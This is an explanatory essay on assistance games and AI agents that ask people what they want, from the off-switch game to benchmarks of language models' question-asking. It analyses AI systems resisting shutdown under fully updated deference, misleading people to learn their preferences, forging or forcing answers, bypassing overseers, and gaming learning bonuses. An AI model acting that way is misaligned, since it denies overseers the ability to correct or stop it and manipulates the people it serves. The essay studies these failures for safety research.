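An assistant that shares a person's goal exactly may still have reason to mislead them in order to learn what they want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything. It defines interference as giving the person less information than another action with the same effects on the world would have given. In one example, a person picks one of two computers to run a job. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processors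 (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the processor's brand. Both computers are built for CPUs, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant alters the display so that one of them appears to be built for GPUs. Her choice now reveals whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs, and the assistant uses this later to schedule her jobs. At worst, she gets the brand she likes less this time.

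The person in this example picks what looks best to her. She could instead use her choice as a code, with the first computer meaning "I like GPUs", but the two players would have to agree on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal solution requires either such a code or interference by the assistant. This is true even if the assistant can send messages to the person. If both can send messages freely, there is always an optimal solution in which the person acts naturally and the assistant does not interfere.

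Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because real messages take time and people and machines misunderstand each other. Asking about every decision is cumbersome for an assistant that has many to make. Designers can weaken its incentive to set up a test instead by making questions quick to answer.

Sharing a goal can also make an assistant more open. In another example from the paper, an assistant installs software on a machine where error logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does not run it. The assistant's best plan is to turn logging on so that the person can see whether the installation failed. This raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant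 which knows nothing the person doesn't know never needs to interfere, as long as the person acts optimally.

### Once the agent has learned enough

Every answer reduces the uncertainty that made the agent ask. This does no harm with ordinary questions, since a robot that knows the household wants tidying should stop asking and tidy. But in the off-switch game, that uncertainty is the robot's only reason to let people stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the loss of this reason the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that an agent can foresee having learned all it can from people, and so has a reason to resist being switched off now.

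Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that thinks people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, sees a programmer reach for the off switch, and concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it now guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they actually want, which may be worth more to the AI than guessing. But the AI calculates that its best option is to refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two people want, and then make it.

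The household robot faces the same choice. Suppose the household wants to switch it off and do the job itself, more slowly. The robot values that outcome at 6 on average. If it cannot ask what the household wants, it expects a value of 5 from tidying on a guess, so it lets the household switch it off. If it can ask first, it expects 7, so it resists.

If the household wants either tidying or cooking and nothing else matters, resistance leaves it better off, with 7 instead of 6. But suppose a child is ill upstairs and any noise is worth −20 to the household, which neither of the robot's reward functions includes. The robot still calculates 7, so it overrides the people who know why it should stop, asks "tidying or cooking?" and starts work once it has an answer.

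Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL and off-switch papers, replied to Yudkowsky in the same article. He said that the paperclip story assumes a prior that gives zero probability to every wish except three absurd ones. An AI that started from a broad, weak prior would move gradually towards the truth, and in the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Refusing to be switched off in order to keep observing, he argued, is acceptable only if observing is certain to be harmless. If the prior leaves out the exact truth but includes a reward function that would bring people 99.9% of the value, people would probably still do much better than they would by their own efforts.

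Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth the effort, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects this average to be far from what people value for any learning rule that anybody now knows how to write down. If somebody did find the right rule, the resulting AI would never need correcting, but it would still not accept correction.

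Russell's reply is sound on its assumptions. If the prior includes the true reward function, the answer model is right and the evidence can separate the candidates, the agent ends up knowing what people want, and they lose little when it stops deferring. But his figure of 99.9% measures how good the outcome is, not how closely the learned reward function matches the true one. A function that was right about everything except the sick child would match almost perfectly and still leave the household worse off by 20. Designers would have to show that their prior contains a function that leads to good outcomes, which is most of the original problem.

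The evidence may also fit more than one account of what people want. In a discussion of CIRL, the researcher Jessica Taylor gave the example of people who eat apples. They may like apples, or they may not like them and eat them irrationally. If both explanations predict the same behaviour, no amount of observation will show which is right.

The off-switch game also depends on the robot having no other way to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the household judges the old letters correctly 90% of the time, while reading them would settle the matter. Announcing the plan is worth 0.81 and reading the letters is worth 0.95, so the robot prefers to bypass the household, even though it still wants to know what people want.

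An agent with compensation terms would have stopped when told, even with a badly mistaken goal, because its obedience never depended on being unsure what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) draws a similar contrast between assistance games and Nayebi's ranked reward functions, which do not require the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. An agent that treats human wishes as a fact to be discovered is more helpful while it is unsure of them, but it offers no independent protection once it is no longer unsure.

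### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests how much depends on the designers getting the model right. In its example, a person's parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1, so the risky action is slightly better when $\theta$ is 0 and disastrous when $\theta$ is 1. In 10% of cases a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$. That is more than 1 for either value of $\theta$, so this robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it and however much it learns about $\theta$.

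When the error coincides with $\theta=1$, which happens 5% of the time, the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average payoff is about −1. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. In a version where the robot must shut down on command, whatever its calculations, the person can order the safe action first and then a shutdown, for an average payoff of 0.9. If the robot can steer around the point where the shutdown command works, the losses return.

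Carey explains that the theorems about deferring do not apply here because they assume that the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ and its reward function are correct. An off switch is there for cases in which something has gone wrong, and the assumption is likely to be false in those cases. His example is small and he chose the numbers to make the failure severe, but the error that causes it is simple, a single wrong sign.

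A mistake in the answer model can cause harm even when the reward functions are right. Suppose the household always answers correctly, but the robot's model assumes the household's answers are correct only 60% of the time. At that reliability the robot would tidy regardless of the answer, so it does not ask, and the household loses 2 a day. Because the robot never asks, it gets no answers that could reveal the mistake.

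The opposite mistake is to give an answer too much weight. Suppose everybody says yes to "You'd like me to tidy, wouldn't you?", and the robot treats the yes as a neutral answer that is right 80% of the time. After one yes, it is 80% sure that the household wants tidying. After three, if it treats them as independent, it is 98% sure. It would then ignore a plain "cook" unless it thought the speaker was right more than about 98% of the time. The robot did not plan to steer anyone, because its model treats leading and neutral questions as equally informative. For the same reason, it has no incentive to avoid leading questions.

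The agent's location can also distort the answers it receives. Suppose boiler noise makes "come up" sound like "carry on" whenever the robot is in the cellar. If its answer model omits the boiler, the robot will conclude that the household likes having it in the cellar, and stay there. Everitt and Hutter note that researchers have constructed a case in which CIRL fails to prevent corruption of the agent's evidence. They recommend using evidence that people give about a situation from outside it, such as a remark made upstairs about the cellar, so that the agent can check one source against another.

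*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) argued that CIRL has no proper model of a person except as someone who knows the reward function, and that an agent would exploit this by forcing people to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. Armstrong's critics replied that he had misdescribed the design. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaved this way. If the agent realises that its own actions caused an answer, it does not treat the answer as evidence, and if it does not realise this, it has no reason to cause the answer.

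In Taylor's example, an AI assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to somebody who likes it and −5 to somebody who doesn't, and people correctly report whether they like it 80% of the time. Giving the person heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the AI expects to learn just as much from asking without giving any, so it does not give the drug.

She then worked out that, to choose to give a person heroin, an agent would need one model to predict what people will say and a separate one to interpret what they have said. The first model correctly predicts that a person who has been given heroin will ask for more. The second treats the request as an ordinary report that is right 80% of the time, which raises the probability that the person likes heroin to about 73%. The agent then values giving the drug at about 2.3 and gives it. Taylor and Christiano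 both objected that nobody had proposed a learner with two inconsistent models.

Armstrong replied that he had a slightly different model in mind, an agent that assumes people always do what is best for them. If it predicts that someone forced to take heroin will want more, it concludes that this person likes heroin once forced to take it. In another of his examples, someone at gunpoint says they are perfectly happy, and the agent infers that people enjoy being threatened.

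Christiano and Taylor are right that a single consistent model removes the motive to steer the learning. Armstrong's agent does not steer its learning, but the person still gets heroin because the agent had a false belief about heroin before it acted. Only an accurate answer model protects people from an agent that misreads its evidence.

Separate models are also more plausible than the critics suggested. Everitt and Hutter point out that engineers like to build systems from separate components, and that full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation. In the household robot, one component might predict that forcing the answer will produce "tidy", while another treats any "tidy" answer as 80% reliable. The robot would then expect 8 from forcing the answer and 5.6 from asking honestly, so the incentive to forge would return, and the household would get 5.

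For systems built in parts, Everitt and Hutter propose checking each plan for the kind of shift that unriggability forbids. The agent may follow a plan only if the predicting component expects the interpreting component's beliefs to stay the same on average. This rules out forcing the answer. But if the predicting component can already predict that the household will say "cook", the test also rules out asking an honest question, and they warn that in some cases no plan would pass.

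## Adding a reward for learning

A fact-based learner asks people what they want because true answers help it serve them, but it needs an accurate model of how people answer. Designers can instead take an agent that has no reason to ask, or a bad reason, and reward it for learning. Whether this works depends on what exactly the designers reward, because the agent will get the reward in whatever way is easiest.

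### A bonus for each question

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong suggested that designers might want an agent to seek out its values, at least at first. He warned that a preference for learning would upset the balance of an indifferent agent, but thought the preference's effect "could be precisely estimated and quantified".

The household robot with compensation terms expects a value of 5 whatever it hears. If its designers add a bonus of 0.5 for asking a question once a day, it will give up at most 0.5 a day to ask, a limit the designers choose. The answer-defined robot will give up as much as 3 to force an answer, and that figure depends on how much the two jobs differ in value, which its designers may not know.

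If the bonus has no daily limit, the robot asks too many questions. Suppose each question lowers both the robot's reward and the household's payoff by 0.1. The robot still gains 0.4 from every question, so it never has a reason to stop. After twenty questions, the robot has gained 8, while the household's payoff has fallen from 7 to 5, the same as with a robot that never asks.

A daily limit caps the number of questions but does not make them useful. The compensation still cancels whatever the answer is worth, so the robot gains as much from asking an irrelevant question, or from asking about the day's work after it is over. The right bonus also depends on the robot's beliefs. An answer is worth 2 to the household at even odds, but only 0.4 when the robot is rightly 90% sure that the household wants tidying. A robot with a fixed bonus of 2 would interrupt people for an answer worth 0.4 even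 if the interruption lowered their payoff by 1.

Designers could reward the agent for what it has learned instead of for asking, but then it may avoid information. Armstrong's example is an agent that expects somebody to contradict the people it has already spoken to, which would make it "unlearn" some of its values. Suppose the robot with compensation terms earns a bonus of 1 if it ends the day at least 80% sure of what the household wants. It asks the teenager, who is right 80% of the time, and hears "cook". A second person, equally reliable, would contradict the teenager 32% of the time and bring the robot back to even odds. The second opinion is worth 0.96 to the household, because the robot would tidy instead of cooking if the two disagreed. But asking would lower the robot's expected bonus by 0.32, so it doesn't ask.

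Some recent training methods for language models also penalise needless questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to answer requests about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, with another model playing the user. A model earned 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and lost 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. The trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones, compared with 17% and 4% without this bonus.

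The penalty matters because needless questions can make the results worse. On a scale from 0 to 1 of how closely answers matched the correct ones, an untrained model told to ask every time scored 0.18, and one that always answered immediately scored 0.31. Li and colleagues' trained model scored 0.80. But their bonus requires labels showing which requests are ambiguous, so someone must already know when a question is needed.

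Designers can also reward the quality of the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to ask about incomplete software tasks, gives equal weight to four properties. Questions should ask for information missing from the task description, be specific and distinct from one another, be answerable, and be relevant to the task. These criteria would exclude an irrelevant question, such as whether it is Tuesday, but a leading question such as "You'd like me to tidy, wouldn't you?" could meet all four. None of them measures whether the answer is true.

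### Making every answer equally good

A robot whose goal is defined by a person's answer steers the person toward "tidy" because "tidy" leads to a reward of 10 and "cook" only to 4. In *learning values versus indifference*, Armstrong tried to make the two answers worth the same by adding a compensatory reward, but could not get this compromise to work. He did not list the problems, but the household example shows what some of them might be.

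Suppose the designers add 6 to the cooking reward function. If the goal is cooking, cooking is now worth 10 and anything else is worth 6. If the robot tidies without asking, it now expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

| What the robot does | What the robot expects | What the household gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies without asking | 8 | 5 |
| Asks, hears the truth, acts on it | 10 | 7 |
| Forces the answer "tidy" | 10 | 5 |
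| Forces the answer "cook" | 10 | 2 |

Asking is still worth 2 to the robot, and it gains nothing more by forcing an answer than by asking honestly. This is the compromise Armstrong wanted, but a forged answer is also worth 2 more than no answer. If asking the household lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 and playing a recording of the word "cook" lowers it by 0.05, the robot plays the recording. An agent with compensation terms would neither ask nor play the recording.

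The constant also goes out of date. Suppose the household buys a better oven, and cooking becomes worth 9 when the household wants it. With the extra 6, the robot expects 15 after "cook" and 10 after "tidy", so it expects 12.5 from asking honestly and 15 from forcing the answer "cook". It gains 2.5 by forcing the answer, and the household gets 4.5 instead of 9.5. With no constant, the robot would have gained only 0.5, by forcing "tidy".

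The designers could recalculate the constant whenever circumstances change, so that both answers always lead to 10. After the new oven arrives, the constant falls from 6 to 1 and the robot gains nothing from steering. But the robot then expects 10 from asking, no matter whether dinner is worth 9, 4 or nothing, so it has no reason to buy ingredients or keep the oven working. An agent with compensation terms likewise has no reason to prepare for its later goals.

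The robot may even have a reason to make cooking impossible. If it throws out all the food, cooking is worth 0 and the constant rises to 10. The cooking reward function now gives 10 whatever the robot does, and the tidying function gives 10 for tidying, so the robot can expect 10 by tidying without asking. If throwing out the food takes less effort than asking, the robot throws it out.

A reader of Armstrong's post asked why designers couldn't rescale every reward function so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. After talking to Armstrong, the reader concluded that an agent acts on the reward it can still expect, which depends on what has happened so far. A scale fixed at the start therefore goes out of date, like the 6.

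Rescaling also loses information about how much each wish matters, while adding a constant keeps it. With both jobs on a scale from 0 to 1, a robot that is 60% sure the household wants cooking would cook, giving the household 2.4 on average instead of the 4 it would get from tidying. Extreme outcomes distort the scale further. If the worst policy for cooking includes a kitchen fire worth −1,000, the difference between cooking dinner and not cooking it shrinks from 1 to about 0.004, and the robot has almost no reason to ask.

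### Paying for accurate estimates

An agent can also earn its reward by estimating something accurately. Let $u$ be a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows until the evening, such as how satisfied the household is with the day. The robot has to report an estimate $r$ beforehand, and then earns

$$f(r)+(u-r)f'(r),$$

where $f$ is a convex curve and $f'(r)$ is its slope at $r$. This payment is the height, at $u$, of the straight line that touches the curve at $r$. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it. So if the robot expects $u$ to average $m$, the most it can expect to earn is $f(m)$, and it earns that by reporting $r=m$.

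With $f(r)=r^2$, for example, the payment is $2ru-r^2$. If the robot expects satisfaction of 0.5 and reports 0.5, its expected payment is 0.25. If it reports 0.8 instead, its expected payment is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16.

The same reward gives the robot a reason to look for information. Suppose $u$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the robot has to report 0.5, its expected reward is 0.25. If it can find out the value of $u$ before reporting, it gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5. The gain of 0.25 is the gap between a convex curve and the straight line above it, as in the earlier calculation of what a question is worth.

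*True answers from AI* uses this reward to obtain honest estimates from an AI that might otherwise use its reports to influence people. A random process occasionally erases the report before anyone can read it, and the AI receives its reward only when that happens. The AI therefore gains nothing from how its report affects readers. The report is usually not erased, so people still receive an honest estimate.

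Payments of this kind can also distract an agent from its work. Suppose $u$ measures the value of the work itself and the payment is the agent's whole reward. The agent may then give up some of the work to make $u$ easier to estimate. Designers can limit the loss by choosing a curve that is nearly straight:

$$f(r)=ar^2+(1-a)r,\qquad 0<a\le 1.$$

1. Let $m$ be the highest average value of $u$ that the agent could achieve. By aiming only for that, it can guarantee itself an expected payment of at least $f(m)$.
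2. The curve runs from 0 to 1 and lies below the straight line between its ends. A plan that achieves only $m'$ on average can therefore earn at most $m'$, however much the agent learns.
3. The agent chooses such a plan only if $m'\ge f(m)$, so it loses at most $m-f(m)=a\,m(1-m)$.
4. This is largest when $m$ is one half, where it equals $a/4$.

With $a=0.2$, the agent gives up at most 0.05, which is 0.5 on the household's scale of 0 to 10. But a smaller $a$ also gives the agent less reason to be careful. A report that is wrong by $d$ lowers its expected reward by $ad^2$, which is only 0.002 for an error of 0.1 when $a=0.2$.

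Other curves don't limit the loss. With $f(r)=-\log(1-r)$, the reward grows without bound as $r$ approaches 1, and the agent would give up almost all the value of its work for a 1% chance of being certain that $u$ will be 1. If $u$ has neither an upper nor a lower limit, no convex curve can bound the loss.

The agent can also earn the reward for learning by creating uncertainty and then resolving it. Suppose the robot can do a job that is sure to bring satisfaction of 0.6, or toss a coin that brings 1 or 0. With $f(r)=r^2$, the job earns 0.36 and the coin earns 0.5 on average, if the robot sees how the coin lands before it reports. The robot therefore tosses the coin, even though this lowers average satisfaction by 0.1 and it learns nothing about what the household wants. With $a=0.2$, the job earns 0.552 and the coin still earns 0.5, so the robot does the job.

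In the comments on *True answers from AI*, a reader proposed the more familiar reward $-(r-u)^2$, which also makes honest reports best. The reply was that an agent able to influence $u$ would then try to make it as predictable as possible, whether that made it high or low. The household robot could break the vacuum cleaner and the oven, correctly predict satisfaction of 0, and earn the highest possible reward.

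Neither reward discourages the robot from forcing an answer. Let $u$ be 1 if the household says "tidy" and 0 if it says "cook". With $2ru-r^2$, the robot expects 0.5 from an honest question and 1 from forcing the household to say "tidy". With $-(r-u)^2$, it expects 0 from an honest question and 0 from forcing either answer. Both rewards encourage accurate estimates of $u$, so they favour honest asking only if the robot cannot change $u$.

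### Paying for reduced uncertainty

A more direct bonus rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is one bit when two possibilities are equally likely and zero when the agent is sure. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating theoretical agents, includes "knowledge-seeking" agents that pursue only information. One version's reward for an observation is its entropy beforehand minus its entropy afterwards.

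Suppose the household robot earns 1 for each bit. What it can collect depends on what it is uncertain about:

| What the robot does | Bonus if the household's wish is a fixed fact | Bonus if the answer defines the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an honest question | 1 | 1 |
| Asks a leading question | 0.24 | 1 |
| Forces the answer "tidy" | 0 | 1 |

The robot in the middle column treats a forced "tidy" as no evidence, so it remains just as uncertain. Its leading question is the one that 60% of people who want cooking would agree to. The robot in the right-hand column becomes certain of its goal whatever produced the answer, so it earns the full bonus each time. A bonus for reducing uncertainty is therefore safe from forgery only if the uncertainty is about a fact the agent cannot change.

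*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a similar contrast using Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. A reward-seeking agent would use the box to show itself the highest reward. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it too, because the box's output is easy to predict. Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use the box, because it would learn little from output it had programmed itself. Their argument assumes the box cannot produce random observations.

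The same condition appears in work on language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model for how much an answer raises the probability of the user's true goal. Write $G^*$ for that goal, $x$ for the context, $Q$ for the question and $A$ for the answer. By Bayes' rule, the reward is

$$\log P(G^*\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G^*\mid x)=\log\frac{P(A\mid G^*,Q,x)}{P(A\mid Q,x)}.$$

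The fraction compares the probability of the answer given the true goal with its overall probability. An answer that the model forces has probability one in both cases, so it earns log 1 = 0. But the derivation assumes that the user's intent is fixed before the question, so the question alone cannot change the probability of $G^*$. That step fails if a question can change what the user wants.

Li and colleagues combine their signed bonus with a reward of this type. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct final answer. When they let the model in training measure this itself, its accuracy score fell from 0.80 to 0.61, and it asked questions on 23% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. They attribute this to the score shifting as the model changed. The reward also depends on honest replies. The model scored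 0.68 when a weak model played the user. The weak model's replies were consistent with the user's intent in only one of the eight cases they checked.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a different kind of learning. The model earns a bonus when a reply changes what it does next. The bonus is the log probability of the model's next action given the reply, minus the log probability of the same action if the reply had been "No information found."

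They prove that this bonus equals, on average, the amount of information the reply carries about the next action. By that measure a forged answer would earn nothing, because the agent could predict it. But the proof compares the agent's choice with an average over all the replies it might have received, whereas the training compares it with what the agent would do after a fixed placeholder reply. Suppose the household robot tidies when it has no information, and forges the answer "cook". It then cooks, which it would rarely have done after the placeholder, so it earns a large bonus.

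Kong and colleagues tested for a simpler trick, in which a model asks vague questions that draw long replies. With the full method, 59% of the tenth of turns that earned the highest bonuses were requests for specific missing details, and 12% were generic questions such as "How can I help you today?" The full method gives the bonus less weight when several attempts at a task produce clearly different results, since those results can then guide the training. Without this adjustment, the share of specific requests fell to 32%, the share of generic questions rose to 31%, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

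The reward still has to include success at the task. Averaged over all benchmarks, one model scored 0.267 before training, 0.312 after training on the bonus alone and 0.455 after training on the bonus and task success together. Kong and colleagues also meant the bonus to guide training where success is rare. Early in training on the hardest benchmark, every attempt had the same result in 76% of the groups of attempts they compared, so success alone gave the model nothing to learn from in those groups. Even so, the full method beat the best rival training method by at most 0.013 on that benchmark, compared with more than 0.07 on a programming benchmark.

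For a fact-based learner that can already calculate what an answer is worth, a bonus mostly does harm. It can reward information that is worth nothing. An answer from someone who is right 70% of the time gives the robot 0.12 bits, even if the robot would tidy whatever they said. A bonus would also make the robot more willing to pressure people. Relentless questioning that always finds the truth gives 1 bit, while a polite question that is answered correctly 80% of the time gives 0.28. With a bonus of 1 per bit, the advantage of relentless over polite questioning for one day's work rises from 1.4 to 2.1.

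Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant judges a question by how much the answer would improve its work. It did better than assistants that asked for the sake of information, and it asked fewer questions. On a household planning task, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than an assistant specially trained to ask, with a fifth as many questions.

### Paying to see the reward

Other researchers penalize learning instead of rewarding it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees the reward for an action only if it accepts a fixed penalty. Rewards it does not see still count towards its total. The agent therefore has a reason to ask only when seeing a reward would improve its later choices by more than the penalty.

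In the simplest case, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, the best strategy is to give up some reward to learn for a while and then stop for good. If the agent declines to do this once, it faces the same choice with the same knowledge and less time to use what it might learn, so learning is even less worthwhile than before.

Deciding when to stop observing is difficult. One more observation seldom changes which action looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation often calculates that observing is worth nothing and stops too soon. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many observations it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent observes if their total cost is less than some multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to its current favourite action. In their tests this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it worked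 more reliably across high and low observation costs.

An agent that moves through a series of situations can avoid more questions by choosing what to ask about. It never needs to ask about the reward for something it cannot avoid, such as the opening position in chess. It can also learn how its actions change the world without asking, and use that to decide which rewards are worth asking about.

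Later work drops the assumption that the agent can always observe its reward by accepting a penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies "monitored" problems, in which a separate process decides whether the agent sees its reward. In one example, the agent pushes a button to turn monitoring on and loses some reward while it is on. The best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off, but an agent must push the button first if it doesn't yet know where the goal is.

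The monitoring can also depend on where a human expert is or whether a device has battery left. If the household robot could see its rewards only over the intercom, then unlike the robot with compensation terms, it would have a reason to replace the intercom's flat battery, but only until it had learned enough.

An agent may never be able to observe some rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the agent plan which rewards it can observe, and defines a cautious standard of success for cases where some are unobservable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) proposes estimating unseen rewards from similar situations, and calls a problem "hopeless" if the agent can never observe any reward.

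*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a limit on how much human feedback the agent can request, and the agent should ask only when its learning stalls or goes backwards. The feedback also enters the agent's reward. This could give the agent an incentive to ask when it expects praise, so the design uses a method of adding rewards that should leave the best behaviour unchanged.

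An agent that must give up some reward to see its rewards has no reason to forge what it sees, because rewards count whether or not it sees them. But this protects people only if the reward measures what they want rather than what somebody reports. If the robot's reward is the score the household gives it each evening, sweeping the dirt under the rug raises that score even if the robot never looks at the score.

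## Testing whether trained assistants ask

Calculations can show whether an agent with a given goal would have a reason to ask, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems do ask. The first relevant experiments used small assistance games.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and out of reach. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three need the same crust. The robot's best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A robot that has to settle its goal before it starts work cannot follow this plan, because it can't ask questions after it starts. An agent that plans its questions together with its work also skips any question whose answer would not affect what it does. The paper studies agents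 that behave optimally, so its examples don't show how to train one.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant alongside a second agent that knew the task. The assistant learned to seek information and interpret the other agent's replies without being given demonstrations or a reward function for the particular task. It then worked with a person, and the pair did better than a person working alone.

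An assistant can also do harm if it misjudges what the person knows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes an agent that helps a person choose repeatedly among several options while they are still finding out which they like. In simulation, an agent with a correct model of how the person learns reduced losses for all four kinds of inefficient learner. An agent that assumed the person already knew what they liked could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

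### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both receive a reward of 1 whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 for each mistake.

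A standard trial-and-error method failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the finished house and the person's next move, and had the assistant plan ahead using these predictions. With a simulated builder, the results were:

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated builder | Share of the house finished | Share built by the assistant |
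|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| Trained on the assistance game | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with this assistant than when they built alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. It learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

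This is good evidence that an agent can learn a complicated goal from a person while working towards it, but not evidence about asking, because the assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The assistant's success also depended on a realistic model of the builder. Simulated builders that only maximised reward worked much faster than real people and predicted their moves badly. The best simulated builders combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions.

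Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, to make the training signal less noisy. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### How often language models ask

Experiments on language models usually start from a complete task. Researchers remove a detail the model needs and give it a tool to question a simulated user, usually another language model that knows the detail.

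In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks in this way from three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering office work in a simulated company, code repair, and the use of online tools. They ran each model three times on every task, with and without the chance to ask, and counted a task as solved if at least one try succeeded. The table shows three of their five models.

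| Model | Tries with a question, tool use | Tasks solved without and with asking | Tries with a question, code repair | Tasks solved without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

The same model can ask often in one setting and rarely in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its tries at the office tasks, but in only 11% at code repair. The set-up matters even within a single benchmark. When Gulati and colleagues gave these three models 100 sessions each on incomplete office tasks from the same collection, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, compared with 87%, 79% and 32% for Pu and colleagues. An ask rate therefore depends on the instructions and tasks as well as the model.

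In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. In the researchers' tool-use experiment, information about the goal had lost most of its value by that point. But late questions cannot explain most of the failures on office tasks where the goal was missing, because giving the models complete instructions from the start raised success on those tasks only from 12% to 20%.

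*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through real runs, but kept the history, the current situation and the available actions. The model could then act or ask. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a simulated science laboratory and 95% in a simulated online shop. It may sometimes have guessed the task from the history, although the researchers checked for remaining clues to the goal.

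The newest models still seldom ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that called for information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of 609 questions, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

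### What asking does for the task

Asking led to large gains in Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, but every model that solved all the complete tasks still solved fewer than 80% of the incomplete ones when it could ask. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions. A language model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the tries in which it asked a question.

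*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 harder tasks, half of them code repair and half database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or contradictory requirements, and a model must resolve all of them to pass. Models passed 86–91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for it. On code repair, the pass rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

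Trinh and colleagues score the questions separately from the task. Precision, $P$, is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall, $C$, is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. The combined score is

$$\frac{2PC}{P+C}.$$

A model that asks fifty questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The best model on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, had 54% precision and 61% recall. A model that finds each gap independently with a probability of 61% would find all the gaps in a four-gap task 14% of the time.

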